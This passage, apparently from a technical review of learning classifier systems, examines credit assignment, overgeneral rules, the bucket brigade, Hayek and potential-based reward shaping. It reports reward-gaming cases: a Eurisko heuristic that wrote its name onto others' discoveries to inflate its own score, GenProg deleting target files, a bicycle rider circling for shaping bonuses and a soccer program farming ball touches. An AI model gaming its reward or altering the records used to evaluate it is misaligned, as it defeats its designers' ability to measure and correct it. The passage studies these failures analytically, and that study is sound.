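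The two definitions can disagree in either direction. Suppose action 1 is correct in both states but yields a reward of 1000 in one and 200 in the other. The rule "# then 1" is never wrong, so there is no reason for a strength-based system to reject it. But it predicts 600, which is always off by 400, so XCS will replace it with a specific rule for each state. The opposite case occurs in Bull and Hurst's one-step task, where action 1 yields 1000 in both states, while action 0 yields 3000 in state 0 and 8 in state 1. The rule "# then 1" is wrong in state 0, where action 0 would yield 2000 more, but its prediction is perfect and XCS keeps it. This does no harm, since XCS also has a rule that predicts 3000 for action 0 in state 0.

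### What accuracy costs

XCS builds a complete map, with accurate predictions for bad actions as well as good ones. For this, XCS needs four rules in the 1000/200 task, although two are enough to act correctly. Cliff and Ross's 18-cell corridor, with eight moves in each cell, has 144 combinations of cell and move to predict, of which only 18 are correct. General rules reduce both numbers, but XCS still tends to need a larger population and more experience.

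In *Accuracy-based Learning Classifier Systems*, Bernadó-Mansilla and Garrell-Guiu proposed UCS, which can be used when a designer can label the correct answer for every training case. UCS learns from these labels and evolves a map of only the best actions, more efficiently than XCS evolves its complete map. In the original UCS, a well-tested rule's fitness is the fraction of cases it classifies correctly, raised to a power ν. Rewards do not affect fitness, so "# then 0" would have a fitness of 0.5^ν in the 1000/200 task whatever the rewards in the two states.

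The exponent ν matters a great deal. Kovacs and colleagues report that UCS reached 100% training accuracy on a multiplexer with 11 inputs when ν was 10 or more, but never improved on its initial random level when ν was 5. Without an exponent, a rule that is right 90% of the time would leave nine offspring for every ten left by a perfect rule. With ν = 10, it would leave about three and a half. Fitness ranks the rules in the same order at both settings, so UCS failed at ν = 5 because selection pressure was too weak, not because the measure was misleading.

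Differences in reward also limit how far XCS can generalise. In a straight corridor with food at the east end, a reward of 1000 and a discount factor of 0.71, going east is always right, so one rule could solve the task. But going east is worth 1000 in the cell next to the food, 710 one cell back and 504 two cells back. A rule that covers the first two cells predicts 855 and is off by 145 each time. With an error threshold of 10, XCS needs a separate rule for each of the first eight cells. From the ninth cell onwards, the values of neighbouring cells are close enough that one rule can cover two of them and still count as accurate.

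The same tolerance also lets wrong rules through. In a winding corridor with the same reward and discount, the correct move is worth 11.7 in the 14th cell from the food and 8.3 in the 15th, while walking into a tree in the 15th is worth 5.9. Suppose a rule makes the correct move in the 14th cell but walks into a tree in the 15th. It predicts 8.8 and is off by only 2.9, so XCS treats it as perfectly accurate, and its generality helps it spread. If it displaces the specific rule for walking into that tree, XCS will predict 8.8 for the tree and 8.3 for the correct move. Such a rule is a strong overgeneral, which XCS was designed to exclude. A lower threshold would expose the rule, but XCS would then need more rules and be less tolerant of small random variations in reward.

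XCS has had difficulties of this kind on long tasks. Bull and Hurst cite work by Alwyn Barry, who found that XCS has trouble distinguishing accurate rules from inaccurate ones far from the goal because the discounted rewards there are so small. Pier Luca Lanzi tested XCS in Woods14, the 18-cell corridor. Even after he changed the balance of exploration and other settings, the animal took around 250 steps to reach the food, when the best possible average was 9.5. It reached the optimum when he added an operator that removes # characters from inaccurate rules. Lanzi attributed the problem to the animal visiting some cells too rarely, which left XCS with too little evidence to generalise from. Wilson later found other changes that produced optimal behaviour.

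### Accuracy is a proxy too

XCS breeds for predictability because predictability usually separates good rules from overgeneral ones. But a rule can also be hard to predict because the reward itself is random. In his 2004 paper, Kovacs used this to design fit overgenerals for XCS, which are overgeneral rules with higher fitness than the better rules they compete with. He made the variance of the reward differ between states.

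A small example, with numbers made up for illustration, shows how that can work. An action pays 0 or 1000 with equal probability in state 0, and always 400 in state 1. A rule for state 0 alone predicts 500, which is the best possible prediction, and is off by 500 every time. A rule that covers both states predicts 450. It is off by 450 or 550 in state 0 and by 50 in state 1, so its mean error is

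¼ × 450 + ¼ × 550 + ½ × 50 = 275.

This rule is overgeneral by the accuracy-based definition, because the average payments of 500 and 400 differ enough to put its error above the threshold even without the randomness. But its error is little more than half that of the specific rule, so with ν = 5 its accuracy is about 20 times as high, from (500/275)⁵.

In state 0, the overgeneral rule therefore gets about 95% of the relative accuracy and the specific rule gets 5%. In state 1, the overgeneral rule gets almost nothing, because that state's specific rule predicts 400 without error. The overgeneral rule's fitness averages about 0.48 across the two states, which is still ten times that of the specific rule for state 0.

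With these fitness values, XCS predicts about 455 for the action in state 0, when its true average is 500. How much this affects behaviour depends on the other actions available. If another action always gives a reward of 475 there, XCS will choose that one and receive 25 less per visit on average.

After a million trials, the specific rule's error would still be 500, because ε measures the spread of the payments as well as the error in their estimated average. In a strength-based system the specific rule would be fitter, because its payments average 500 and the overgeneral rule's average 450. This agrees with Kovacs's finding that the overgenerals he designed for XCS are not fit in a strength-based system. He concludes that each system has its own weakness.

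### Dividing the reward

The earlier calculations for the 1000/200 task left out how ZCS splits reward among rules that act together. Bull and Hurst show that this splitting changes which rules outcompete the others.

Suppose a population consists of 300 copies of the two correct rules. If there are 150 of each, a copy of "0 then 0" receives 1000/150, or 6.7, each time it acts, while a copy of "1 then 1" receives 1.3. Selection therefore produces more copies of the first, which lowers the reward each of them receives. The numbers stop changing at 250 copies for state 0 and 50 for state 1, because every copy then receives 4.

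An added copy of "# then 0" receives 4 in state 0 and nothing in state 1, so it averages 2 per use, half as much as any correct rule. The condition for a strong overgeneral, pc + (1 − p)i > a, now applies to shares instead of whole rewards. At the balance point the shares c and a are equal and i is zero, so the condition fails for every p below 1. Sharing makes correct actions earn the same reward in every state, which the designer would otherwise have to arrange by hand, but it takes time. At 150 copies each, the overgeneral rule would still average 3.3 against 1.3 for "1 then 1", and it keeps its advantage until state 0 has two and a half times as many copies as state 1.

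Bull and Hurst added sharing to their simplest model, in which breeding by strength alone had left only one type of rule. The population then settled on a mixture that included correct rules for both states but not the overgeneral rule "# then 0".

They call this outcome optimal on average because the correct rules outnumber the others. But because each rule has equal strength, the number of rules for an action is proportional to the action's reward. In state 0, where the reward is 3000 for the correct action and 1000 for the wrong one, ZCS would still choose wrongly about a quarter of the time if it picked actions in proportion to total strength.

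The simplest model also fails when a wrong action earns a large reward. Bull and Hurst raised the reward for the wrong action in state 1 from 8 to 800, and "# then 0" became more common than any correct rule for that state. This happens because rules share the reward. When few rules recommend the wrong action, each gets a large part of the 800, while the correct rules divide 1000 among many. Rules for the wrong action multiply until their shares are no larger than the correct rules' shares, which happens when there are four of them for every five correct ones.

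A fuller model added two features of ZCS that the simplest one lacks: gradual updates of strength, at the learning rate β, and the tax on matching rules that did not act. The tax favours whichever action is already winning. In the task with the 800 payment, the outcome depended on β:

| Task in the model | β = 0.2 | β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| One step | only correct rules remain | "# then 0" outnumbers the correct rules for state 1 |
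| One step, starting with almost only general rules | only correct rules remain, after a delay | "# then 0" outnumbers the correct rules for state 1 |
| Two steps, reward at the end | good solution with some redundant rules | good solution with fewer redundant rules |

Even with the lower learning rate, the overgeneral rule rose at first and declined only as selection balanced the numbers, which is expected from the two-state arithmetic. The higher rate ruined performance on the one-step task but slightly improved it on the two-step task, so reusing a setting that worked well on one task may bring overgeneral rules back on another.

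### ZCS in the mazes

Bull and Hurst then ran ZCS itself, for ten runs of 10,000 trials, in mazes where it had earlier done badly. They measured its performance while it was learning, with random action choices and the genetic algorithm still running, and then over 2,000 further trials with the genetic algorithm switched off, in which it always took the action with the greatest total strength. The table gives the average number of steps to the food. Woods1 is one of Wilson's original grids. Woods101 has two places that look alike, and ZCS had one bit of memory there.

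| Maze | Best possible | Wilson's settings, further trials | New settings, while learning | New settings, further trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woods1 | 1.7 | 2.3 | about 1.9 | optimal |
| Woods14 | 9.5 | not given | about 20 | optimal |
| Woods101 | 2.9 | 3.5 | close to optimal | near optimal |

The optimal result in Woods14 is strong evidence that strength-based fitness can cope with a long corridor. Bull and Hurst also repeated that experiment with the probability of # characters raised from 0.33 to 0.8, which fills the population with general rules, and performance hardly changed. If overgeneral rules fully explained the earlier failures, performance should have been much worse.

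The figure of 20 steps while learning is less impressive. ZCS had good rules by the end, but its random choices and continued breeding of rules made it take twice as many steps as necessary. Bull and Hurst reply that researchers usually report XCS's results only from trials in which it takes its best action and the genetic algorithm is off, and that a system controlling something in real time may not be able to suspend exploration and breeding. The objection is fair, and it means published step counts for the two systems are often not comparable.

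Each maze also needed its own settings. For Woods1, Bull and Hurst raised β to 0.8 and cut the discount factor from 0.71 to 0.02. For Woods14, they used the 800 rules and the β of 0.8 with the original discount factor. For Woods101, they set both β and the discount factor to 0.4 and made mutation and breeding more frequent.

A rough calculation suggests why the corridor needed more rules. Wilson had objected that discounting makes rules for early steps look less fit, so a strength-based system will lose them. Bull and Hurst found that the correct rules in Woods14 had roughly equal strengths at every distance, but that there were fewer rules farther from the food. Discounting therefore affects the number of rules instead of their strength. If the numbers followed the discounted rewards exactly, a population of 400 in a 14-cell corridor would have 117 rules for the cell next to the food and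 1.4 for the farthest cell. A chance deletion could easily remove the last rule for that cell, even if it were as strong as the others, which fits the collapses Cliff and Ross saw at that length. With 800 rules in 18 cells, the farthest cell would get 0.7 of a rule. The real populations must have done better than this, perhaps because general rules serve several cells at once.

The partial map that ZCS learns can help or hinder it when the rewards change. In the model, Bull and Hurst first switched the rewards so that the same actions remained correct but state 1 gave a larger reward than state 0. ZCS adjusted within about 500 generations by changing the proportions of rules it already had. XCS would have to split the rule "# then 1", which no longer receives the same reward in both states. When they instead made the previously wrong action correct in each state, ZCS took about 5,000 generations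 to adjust because it had hardly any rules for those actions. XCS would already have those rules and would only need to update two predictions.

### XCS and its strength-based twin

ZCS and XCS differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot show what accuracy contributes. Kovacs therefore built SB-XCS, which is as similar to XCS as he could make it, except that it uses a rule's strength as its fitness. He ran both systems on a six-input multiplexer and a grid maze, and found that they tend towards different types of solution. In his analysis, strong overgenerals are fit in SB-XCS but not in XCS. Kovacs had already concluded in 2000 that accuracy-based fitness appears to have several significant advantages.

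Bull and Hurst object that these comparisons leave out fitness sharing. If XCS avoids an overgeneral rule that SB-XCS keeps, this shows that accuracy is better than strength without sharing, but ZCS uses sharing. XCS also shares fitness, since the relative accuracies in an action set always add up to 1. To settle the matter, a comparison would have to give the strength-based system sharing too, and tune both systems with equal care on tasks that neither side had picked.

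The choice of tasks also needs care. In *High Classification Accuracy Does Not Imply Effective Genetic Search*, Kovacs and Kerber froze the initial random population, so no breeding took place, and still obtained high accuracy on small logical functions. Small multiplexers are a common test for classifier systems. If random rules can do well on a task, a high score there is weak evidence that selection favoured the right ones.

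Bull and Hurst expect XCS to have the advantage in data mining, where users want a full and readable map of the problem, and ZCS to be useful where such a map is difficult or impossible to obtain. They leave open how hard ZCS is to tune, probably the most important question for anyone who wants to use it. ZCS behaved optimally under settings found after several attempts, which shows that strength-based fitness can work, but a designer with a new task whose optimum is unknown cannot easily tell whether the settings are right.

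### Reward relative to the local average

Lashon Booker's endogenous fitness is another way to remove the differences in reward between states. It credits a rule according to how its reward compares with the local average, which is the reward the system usually receives in the same situation. The system can estimate this average from experience, which it cannot do for the best available reward.

The result depends on how rewards are compared with the local average. Suppose a system in the 1000/200 task still acts at random, so that the local averages are 500 and 100. If fitness is the reward minus the local average, "1 then 1" has a fitness of 100. The overgeneral rule "# then 0" gets 500 in state 0 and −100 in state 1, an average of 200, so it is still fitter. "1 then 1" becomes fitter only once the system chooses correctly more than three-quarters of the time in both states, and by then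 the overgeneral rule may have displaced the rule needed to reach that accuracy.

Dividing by the local average avoids this. The correct rules then both get 2 and the overgeneral rule averages 1. This is the same one-half disadvantage that the overgeneral rule has under fitness sharing at balance, but it applies from the start, before the higher-reward state has filled up with rules. Division causes a problem where the average reward is close to zero, because a small lucky reward there would count as an enormous success.

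## Rules that collect credit for other rules' work

Comparing a rule with the local average corrects for how much reward a situation offers, but it doesn't identify which rule earned the reward. When a task takes several rules in sequence, often only the last one is active when the reward arrives. The earlier rules need some of the credit, or the genetic algorithm will replace them. Holland's bucket brigade passes credit back along the sequence, but it can also give credit to rules that contributed nothing.

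### Holland's bucket brigade

A rule in Holland's system can post a message, and another rule's condition can require that message. Several rules can be active at once. Holland's paper in Grefenstette (1985), *Proceedings of the First International Conference on Genetic Algorithms and Their Applications*, sets out what happens on each time step:

1. Every rule whose condition is met bids a small fraction of its strength. Rules with fewer # characters bid a larger fraction.
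2. The highest bidders become active and lose the amount they bid.
3. Each bid goes in equal parts to the rules that posted the messages the bidder needed.
4. If the environment returns a reward, all the rules active on that step divide it equally.

Suppose rules A, B and C must act in that order, and C's action earns a reward of 100. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of its strength. B's bid goes to A and C's bid goes to B, while A's bid leaves the system because no rule acted before it.

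| Runs completed | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 190 |
| 2 | 100 | 109 | 271 |
| 3 | 101 | 125 | 344 |
| 10 | 163 | 338 | 686 |
| 50 | 899 | 970 | 995 |

On the first run, only C gains, because it pays 10 and receives 100. By the second run, C's bid has risen to 19, so B gains 9. A gains nothing until the third run. All three strengths eventually approach 1000, the level at which a rule pays and receives 100 per run.

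ZCS discounts the credit passed back at each step, so its early rules stay weaker. Holland's version has no discount, so A ends up as strong as C, but a roundabout route also earns as much credit as a short one. Bull (2014) reports in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems* that Wilson noted this weakness in an earlier simulated animal.

### Payment for being active

Holland considered a rule, D, that might live off rule C as a parasite. Like rule B, D posts the message that C needs, but it does not change the environment in the way C needs. When D acts alone, C cannot follow, so D gives up its bid and gets nothing back. Its strength falls until it no longer wins the bidding. Holland set aside the case where B and D are active at the same time.

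In that case, C's bid of 100 is split between B and D, and both settle at a strength of 500. D contributes nothing, yet it is as likely as B to become a parent. Even if D acts without B one time in five, its strength averages 400.

A rule can also collect part of the reward directly. Suppose rule X is active whenever the reward arrives and only burns fuel, which cuts the reward from 100 to 80. X and C each receive 40, so both settle at 400, whereas C alone would have reached 1000. If every further copy of X cuts the reward by another 20, four copies leave 20 to divide, but each copy still collects 4 per run. *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (Baum and Durdanovic, 2000) describes this as a tragedy of the commons. Bull notes that Holland's papers differ on whether all active rules share the reward.

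ZCS avoids this form of free riding by sharing credit only among rules that recommended the chosen action. A redundant rule can still receive a share.

### Partners that compete to be copied

Rules can still harm one another even when they all do necessary work. In *A Critical Review of Classifier Systems* (1989), Stewart Wilson and David Goldberg pointed out that the rules in a chain must cooperate to earn reward but compete to be copied by the genetic algorithm.

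After ten runs in the example, C has 4.2 times A's strength. If the genetic algorithm picks parents in proportion to strength and deletes rules in inverse proportion to it, C is 4.2 times as likely as A to become a parent, and A is 4.2 times as likely as C to be deleted. A second copy of C would add nothing, since the two would only split the reward. Losing A would stop the chain, so C would earn nothing. C's strength correctly measures what C receives, but it is a poor measure of what another copy of C would contribute.

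The same conflict can arise between a general rule and an exception to it. When the general rule would be wrong, the more specific exception outbids it, so the general rule avoids a payment it would not have recovered. The exception thus makes the general rule more profitable, but the genetic algorithm may still replace one with copies of the other.

Breeding less often would help, because after 50 runs the three strengths are within about 10% of one another. But it would also slow the search, and longer chains need longer waits between rounds of breeding. Holland proposed a shortcut, a general rule that stays active throughout a sequence, such as one for "going home". It receives part of the reward at the end, and on the next run its higher bid goes straight to the rule that started the sequence. However, the bucket brigade strengthens such a rule for being active when the reward arrives,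 just as it does X.

### Westerdale's safe reward schemes

Thomas Westerdale called a method of assigning credit safe if its expected adjustment never lowers the average reward per step, whatever the current probability of using each rule. His paper in Grefenstette's proceedings gives an example in which the bucket brigade is not safe.

The task takes three rules in one of three sequences. Westerdale required only that the first two be equally common, and the exact shares here are made up.

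| Sequence | Reward | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| P, M, U | 0 | 40% |
| Q, M, V | 10 | 40% |
| Q, N, W | 0 | 20% |

Half of M's uses lead to the reward of 10, so M receives 5 on average and passes 5 back to whichever rule came before it. P therefore receives 5. Q receives 5 when M follows and nothing when N follows, so it receives 3.3 on average. P never leads to a reward, and Q's runs earn 6.7 on average, but the bucket brigade strengthens P relative to Q because M passes P credit for runs that Q made possible.

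If P's share rises from 40% to 50%, the average reward per run falls from 4 to 3.3. N also loses strength, which brings Q's income closer to P's. But Q can never receive more than P, because the most Q can get is what M gives.

Westerdale's alternative credits each recently active rule with the reward that actually followed, giving slightly less credit for older actions. Under this scheme, P gets nothing and Q gets 6.7. Each time the scheme credits a rule, it scales down all the rules that matched when that rule acted, so that their total returns to its previous value. A rule therefore doesn't gain merely by matching often.

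In *A Reward Scheme for Production Systems with Overlapping Conflict Sets* (1986), Westerdale showed formally that, as the weight on older actions approaches the weight on recent ones, this scheme has the same expected effect as breeding whole strings of rules by their total reward. Fisher's fundamental theorem, a result from population genetics, then implies that the scheme is safe because, as with Price's equation, selecting on the reward itself cannot lower its expected average.

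The guarantee assumes a fixed set of rules and covers only the expected change, so a single adjustment can still make the system worse. The credit is also noisy, since it depends on everything that happened after a rule acted. Westerdale conceded that rewarding rules for reaching a useful intermediate state, as the bucket brigade does, sensibly reduces this noise. He analysed a bucket brigade without bidding because Holland's version was much harder to analyse mathematically. His example shows what can go wrong when a rule passes back its average earnings, but it is not a proof about Holland's exact system.

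### Eurisko

In a well-known case, a rule in Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko took credit for other rules' discoveries. Eurisko picks tasks from an agenda and applies heuristics, or rules of thumb, to them. Some heuristics create or modify others, so the program breeds heuristics, although it is not a standard evolutionary algorithm.

Eurisko stores each concept and heuristic as a record with named slots (Lenat, 1983). The Worth slot holds a number for how valuable the item has proved. The journalist George Johnson reports that in a war game for which Eurisko designed fleets, the Worth of energy guns fell from 500 to 100 after the program found that ships could easily carry enough armour to stop them. Another slot, My Creator, names the person or heuristic that produced the item.

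In Eurisko, the Worth of one new heuristic climbed almost to the maximum of 1000, and Lenat could not at first see what made it so useful. The heuristic looked for new discoveries with high Worth and added its own name to them as a discoverer. Eurisko credited heuristics for the discoveries that carried their names, so the heuristic's Worth kept rising.

Unlike D and X, which had to be active at the right moment to receive credit, this heuristic altered the record that Eurisko used to assign it. In that respect it resembles the GenProg program that deleted its target files. Lenat found such tricks hard to prevent because the heuristics had access to Eurisko's own code, including any safeguards he might add. He eventually protected a small part of the program from modification. This is a single anecdote from Lenat, who kept the source code private during his lifetime, so other researchers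 could not easily check it.

### Selecting whole groups

Poultry breeders face a similar problem. A hen may lay many eggs partly by keeping her cage-mates away from the food, so selecting the best individual layers risks breeding aggression. William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, kept related hens together in cages of nine and selected whole cages by their yield.

Muir reported in 1996 that annual mortality in the group cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth, while annual eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. He still selected for eggs, but a hen's genes no longer gained from eggs she laid at her cage-mates' expense. His control hens were unselected and lived alone, so the experiment shows that selecting groups worked, but not how badly selecting individuals would have done.

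Pittsburgh-style classifier systems apply the same idea to rules. Each candidate is a complete set of rules, and its fitness is the reward the whole set collects, so no procedure has to divide the credit among the rules. X lowers the fitness of every set that contains it. D may survive inside a good set, but it cannot displace B, because a set without B earns nothing.

This approach needs many more trials than the bucket brigade, which adjusts the strengths of the active rules on every step. With 50 rule sets and 100 runs to test each one, a generation takes 5,000 runs and produces a single number for each set.

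Scoring a rule set with a single number also gives no credit for part of a chain. If A, B and C each appear in one random set in ten, and no other rules can replace them, only one set in 1,000 earns any reward. A set that lacks only A scores the same as one that lacks all three. A system that credits single rules can learn C first, from runs in which random moves reach the last step, then B, then A.

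Some proposals compromise between the two. Wilson and Goldberg suggested linking rules into "corporations" that the genetic algorithm would treat as units. Grefenstette's RUDI system, described in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (1988), combined credit for whole rule sets with credit for single rules.

### Property rights in Hayek

Baum and Durdanovic kept separate credit for each part of the system but changed how the parts pay one another. Their system, Hayek, is a population of small programs, called agents, each with some money. In every round, each agent simulates its actions on the current state of the world and estimates what the result is worth. It bids that amount, or all its money if it has less. Only the highest bidder may act, and it pays its bid to the previous winner. It keeps any reward and receives the next winner's bid.

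An agent can collect the reward only if it has bought the world. Suppose the right action earns 100 and competition has pushed the price to 95. An agent that burns fuel would pay 95 and receive 80, losing 15 each time. An idle agent resells the world unchanged, so it profits only if the next buyer pays too much.

Payments between agents also neither create nor destroy money. Baum and Durdanovic argue that if agents make only profitable trades, a new agent can earn money only by increasing the total reward the system collects. Agents can still make unprofitable trades, but those that regularly overbid run out of money and disappear.

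Hayek also eases the conflict between cooperating and being copied. An agent with enough money creates a mutated copy of itself, gives it starting capital and takes a share of its profit. The system removes an agent only if its money falls below its starting capital. A useful early agent like A therefore stays as long as it makes a profit, even if C is much richer.

Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle with four stacks of coloured blocks. The agents had to reproduce the first stack by moving blocks among the other three, and only a complete copy earned a reward. In the best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of puzzles with a target of 200 blocks, using hundreds of agents in sequence. A neural network trained with a standard reinforcement learning method reached eight blocks on an easier version. Both systems used a hand-written function that counted the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek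 reached about 50 blocks and the neural network four.

Control runs tested the payment rules. In one set, Hayek chose each winner at random with probability proportional to its bid, much as ZCS chooses its actions, so an owner could lose the world to a lower bidder. In these runs, Hayek never solved puzzles of more than six blocks, even with the counting function. In other runs, Baum and Durdanovic let payments create money, and the agents came to exploit that source of income instead of solving hard puzzles. These results are good evidence that the payment rules matter, though the comparison with other methods is weaker because Baum and Durdanovic ran the competing methods themselves.

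Hayek needs a lot of computation because every agent must simulate its program before each auction, and the population for the block puzzle contained 1,000 or more agents. The learning runs took about a week on a computer of the time. Agents must also be able to simulate their actions before taking them, which is easy in a block puzzle but may not be possible elsewhere. On Rubik's Cube, Hayek learned to solve about half of a scrambled cube and then stopped improving, because further progress needed long sequences of moves that earned no reward until they were complete.

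## Rewarding progress towards the goal

When a learner has to make many correct moves before it receives any reward, as Hayek did on Rubik's Cube, designers often add rewards for intermediate steps. This is called shaping, a term that comes from the psychologist B. F. Skinner.

If a task needs ten correct moves in a row and each move has eight possible directions, a random controller has about one chance in a billion of earning the final reward. If every correct move earns a small bonus, selection can keep a controller that gets the first move right until a mutation also gets the second one right, and so on. Each move takes about eight random tries to find, so the whole sequence takes around 80.

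But each bonus is a new proxy. It rewards something that usually happens on the way to the goal, and a learner may find a way to collect the bonus without making progress towards the goal.

### Bonuses that outweigh the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then steer it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the rider for driving towards the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The rider drove in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning the reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and losing none of it on the rest.

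Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a short line of positions. The move into the goal earns 100, and every other move earns −1. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each earlier move towards the goal. A rider that goes straight to the goal makes three such moves and collects 106 in total. But with the bonus, a move forward earns 2 and a move back earns −1, so a rider that shuttles back and forth for 500 moves collects 250. Randløv and Alstrøm used reinforcement learning, but an evolutionary algorithm with this total as its fitness would also select the shuttling rider over the direct one.

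A one-time bonus prevents this kind of repetition, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* points out that it can still change which route is best. Suppose food is worth 100 and the discount factor is 0.9. A five-step route to the food is then worth 65.6, and a seven-step route is worth 53.1. If only the longer route passes a landmark, on its third step, and reaching the landmark earns a bonus of 20, the longer route is worth 69.3 and becomes the better choice.

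In another well-known story, a soccer-playing program received a reward for touching the ball and learned to stay beside it and touch it as often as possible. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), this happened because the rewards for touches added up to more than the reward for goals. If a touch earns 0.01 and a goal earns 1, a player that touches the ball twice a second earns as much in 50 seconds as it would from one goal.

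Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell attributed the story to David Andre and Astro Teller, who evolved a team for the 1998 RoboCup simulator competition. Andre and Teller's own paper, *Evolving Team Darwin United* (1999), does not mention it, so the evidence for it is second-hand. The paper does describe a fitness function that would prevent the behaviour in the story. Andre and Teller scored each team on getting near the ball, kicking it, keeping it in the opponents' half, moving about, scoring goals and winning, in rising order of importance. They scaled the scores so that each one outweighed all the less important ones combined. A team could gain only about a hundredth of a point in total by kicking the ball, while one goal was worth at least a whole point.

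The small scores helped Andre and Teller tell bad teams apart before any of them could score a goal. Once a team scored goals regularly, the small scores hardly affected its fitness. To advance to harder games, a team had to score first on an empty field, then against players that stood still and kicked, and then against the 1997 champions. The evolved team finished in the middle of the rankings at the competition, with a win, a loss and a draw. This result does not show how much the shaping contributed, because Andre and Teller report no runs without the small scores and they gave the first generation simple hand-written routines for running to the ball and kicking it.

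### A trainer program for robots

In the 1990s, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti wrote a separate program to watch a robot and reward or punish it for each step. They connected simulated and real robots to Alecsys, which runs several learning classifier systems in parallel (*Robot shaping*, 1994). *Crawling Towards the Light*, Shalizi's review of their later book, describes small wheeled robots with light sensors, bumpers and sonar. The robots' tasks included following a light, running home when there was a loud noise, and finding a light behind an obstacle.

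The trainer program's rewards and punishments changed the strengths of the rules behind the latest action, and a bucket brigade algorithm passed part of each change back to earlier rules. *Incremental Robot Shaping* argues that it is relatively easy to score the robot's behavior with a single number, whereas supervised learning needs detailed feedback at every step.

Dorigo and Colombetti found that dividing a task helped. To make a robot chase lights but hide from noise, they could train one classifier system to chase, another to hide, and a third to choose between them. The chasing system needs no information about the shelter, and the hiding system needs none about the light. If the light and the shelter take four bits each, a single system has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible conditions to search through, while the chasing and hiding systems have 3⁴ = 81 each.

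Shalizi calls the results impressive. The robots fairly quickly became good at their tasks, especially the simple ones. Simulated robots learned better than real ones, but the real ones adapted to the quirks of their parts and even to serious damage. The method also worked on commercial machines, including an industrial arm. The book does not explain quantitatively why some ways of training worked better than others.

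Dorigo and Colombetti recommend that the trainer break the behaviour into simple parts and reward each one separately. Rewarding the system that chooses between the parts is harder, because the rewards for individual choices must together produce the right overall behaviour. They found that combining rewards and punishments worked better than using rewards alone. They largely avoided rewards that come only at the end, because it is difficult to assign credit for them.

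Rewarding every step can also remove the unequal rewards that produce strong overgenerals, provided the trainer gives the same reward for every correct step and strength depends only on this immediate reward.

Rewarding individual steps can still be exploited if the trainer ignores their size. Suppose it gives 1 point for any step towards the light and takes away 1 point for any step away from it. A robot could take ten small steps forward, then one large step back to where it started, and earn 9 points each time. To prevent this, the trainer has to take away as many points for losing ground as it gave for gaining it.

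### Rewards that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out a general way to do this in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is a guess at how promising the state is. A move from s to s′ then earns the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor.

Klassen's example has no discount, so γ is 1. He assigns potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 to the four positions on the line. A move forward still earns a bonus of 3, but a move back now carries a penalty of 3, so each round trip loses 2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

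The proof adds up the extra rewards over an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁ and so on up to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does the corresponding term for every other state between the first and the last. These terms cancel, which leaves

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

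If the final state has a potential of zero, the sum is −Φ(s₀), whatever the learner did. Every policy's expected return changes by the same amount, so the same policies are still the best.

The table shows this for an animal that starts three steps from its food, with γ = 0.9 and a potential equal to minus the number of steps to the food. On one of the two routes, the animal bumps into a tree and wastes a step.

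| Step | Direct route | Extra reward | Route with a bump | Extra reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | from 3 to 2 | 1.2 | from 3 to 2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | from 2 to 1 | 1.1 | stays at 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | from 1 to food | 1.0 | from 2 to 1 | 1.1 |
| 4 | | | from 1 to food | 1.0 |
| Discounted total | | 3.0 | | 3.0 |
| Plain total | | 3.3 | | 3.5 |

The bump earns a small positive reward, but it also delays the later rewards, and the two effects cancel in the discounted total.

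Ng and his colleagues also proved a converse. As Khabibullaev and Dandekar explain in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), no other form of extra reward can guarantee the same optimal policies unless the designer knows more about how the environment works and what it rewards. Any other form changes the optimal policies in some environment, but it may leave them unchanged in the designer's own. For example, an extra reward equal to the original one doubles every reward and never changes which policy is best, but a designer has to know the original reward to set it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) works out the full set of changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

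### What shaping offers whole-episode selection

The cancellation that makes these rewards safe can also make them useless to an evolutionary algorithm. Shaping adds the same constant to every candidate's fitness if fitness is the discounted return of a whole episode, all candidates start in the same state, and the final potential is zero. The constant doesn't change the ranking, so a candidate that stops one step short of the food still scores the same as one that never moves. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) makes the same observation about episodes that miss the goal, and its method gives up the guarantee to get a stronger effect on learning.

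The constant can still affect selection pressure. If the starting potential is −3, scores of 1 and 2 become 4 and 5. Under fitness-proportional selection, the better candidate is then only 1.25 times as likely to be selected as the other, instead of twice as likely. The constant also differs between candidates that start in different places. With the potential from the table, a candidate that starts ten steps from the food gains 10 and one that starts two steps away gains 2, so the designer should test all candidates from the same starting points.

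The guarantee no longer holds if the designer adds up the rewards without discounting them. In the table, the plain total is 3.3 for the direct route and 3.5 for the route with a bump. Each further bump at that spot adds 0.2, so a candidate that walks into the tree 100 times before going to the food beats the direct route by 20. The designer can fix this by also leaving γ out of the extra reward, because the terms then cancel in the plain total.

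Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the same effect in a small grid world. In three runs that never learned the task, episodes that ran out of time collected a plain total reward of 2.51 to 2.77, while episodes that reached the goal collected 2.11 to 2.14. With the plain total as fitness, an evolutionary algorithm would have favoured candidates that never reached the goal. Their learner used reinforcement learning, and the effect does not fully explain its failures, since two runs in ten still never learned the task after they shifted the potential to penalise wasted steps.

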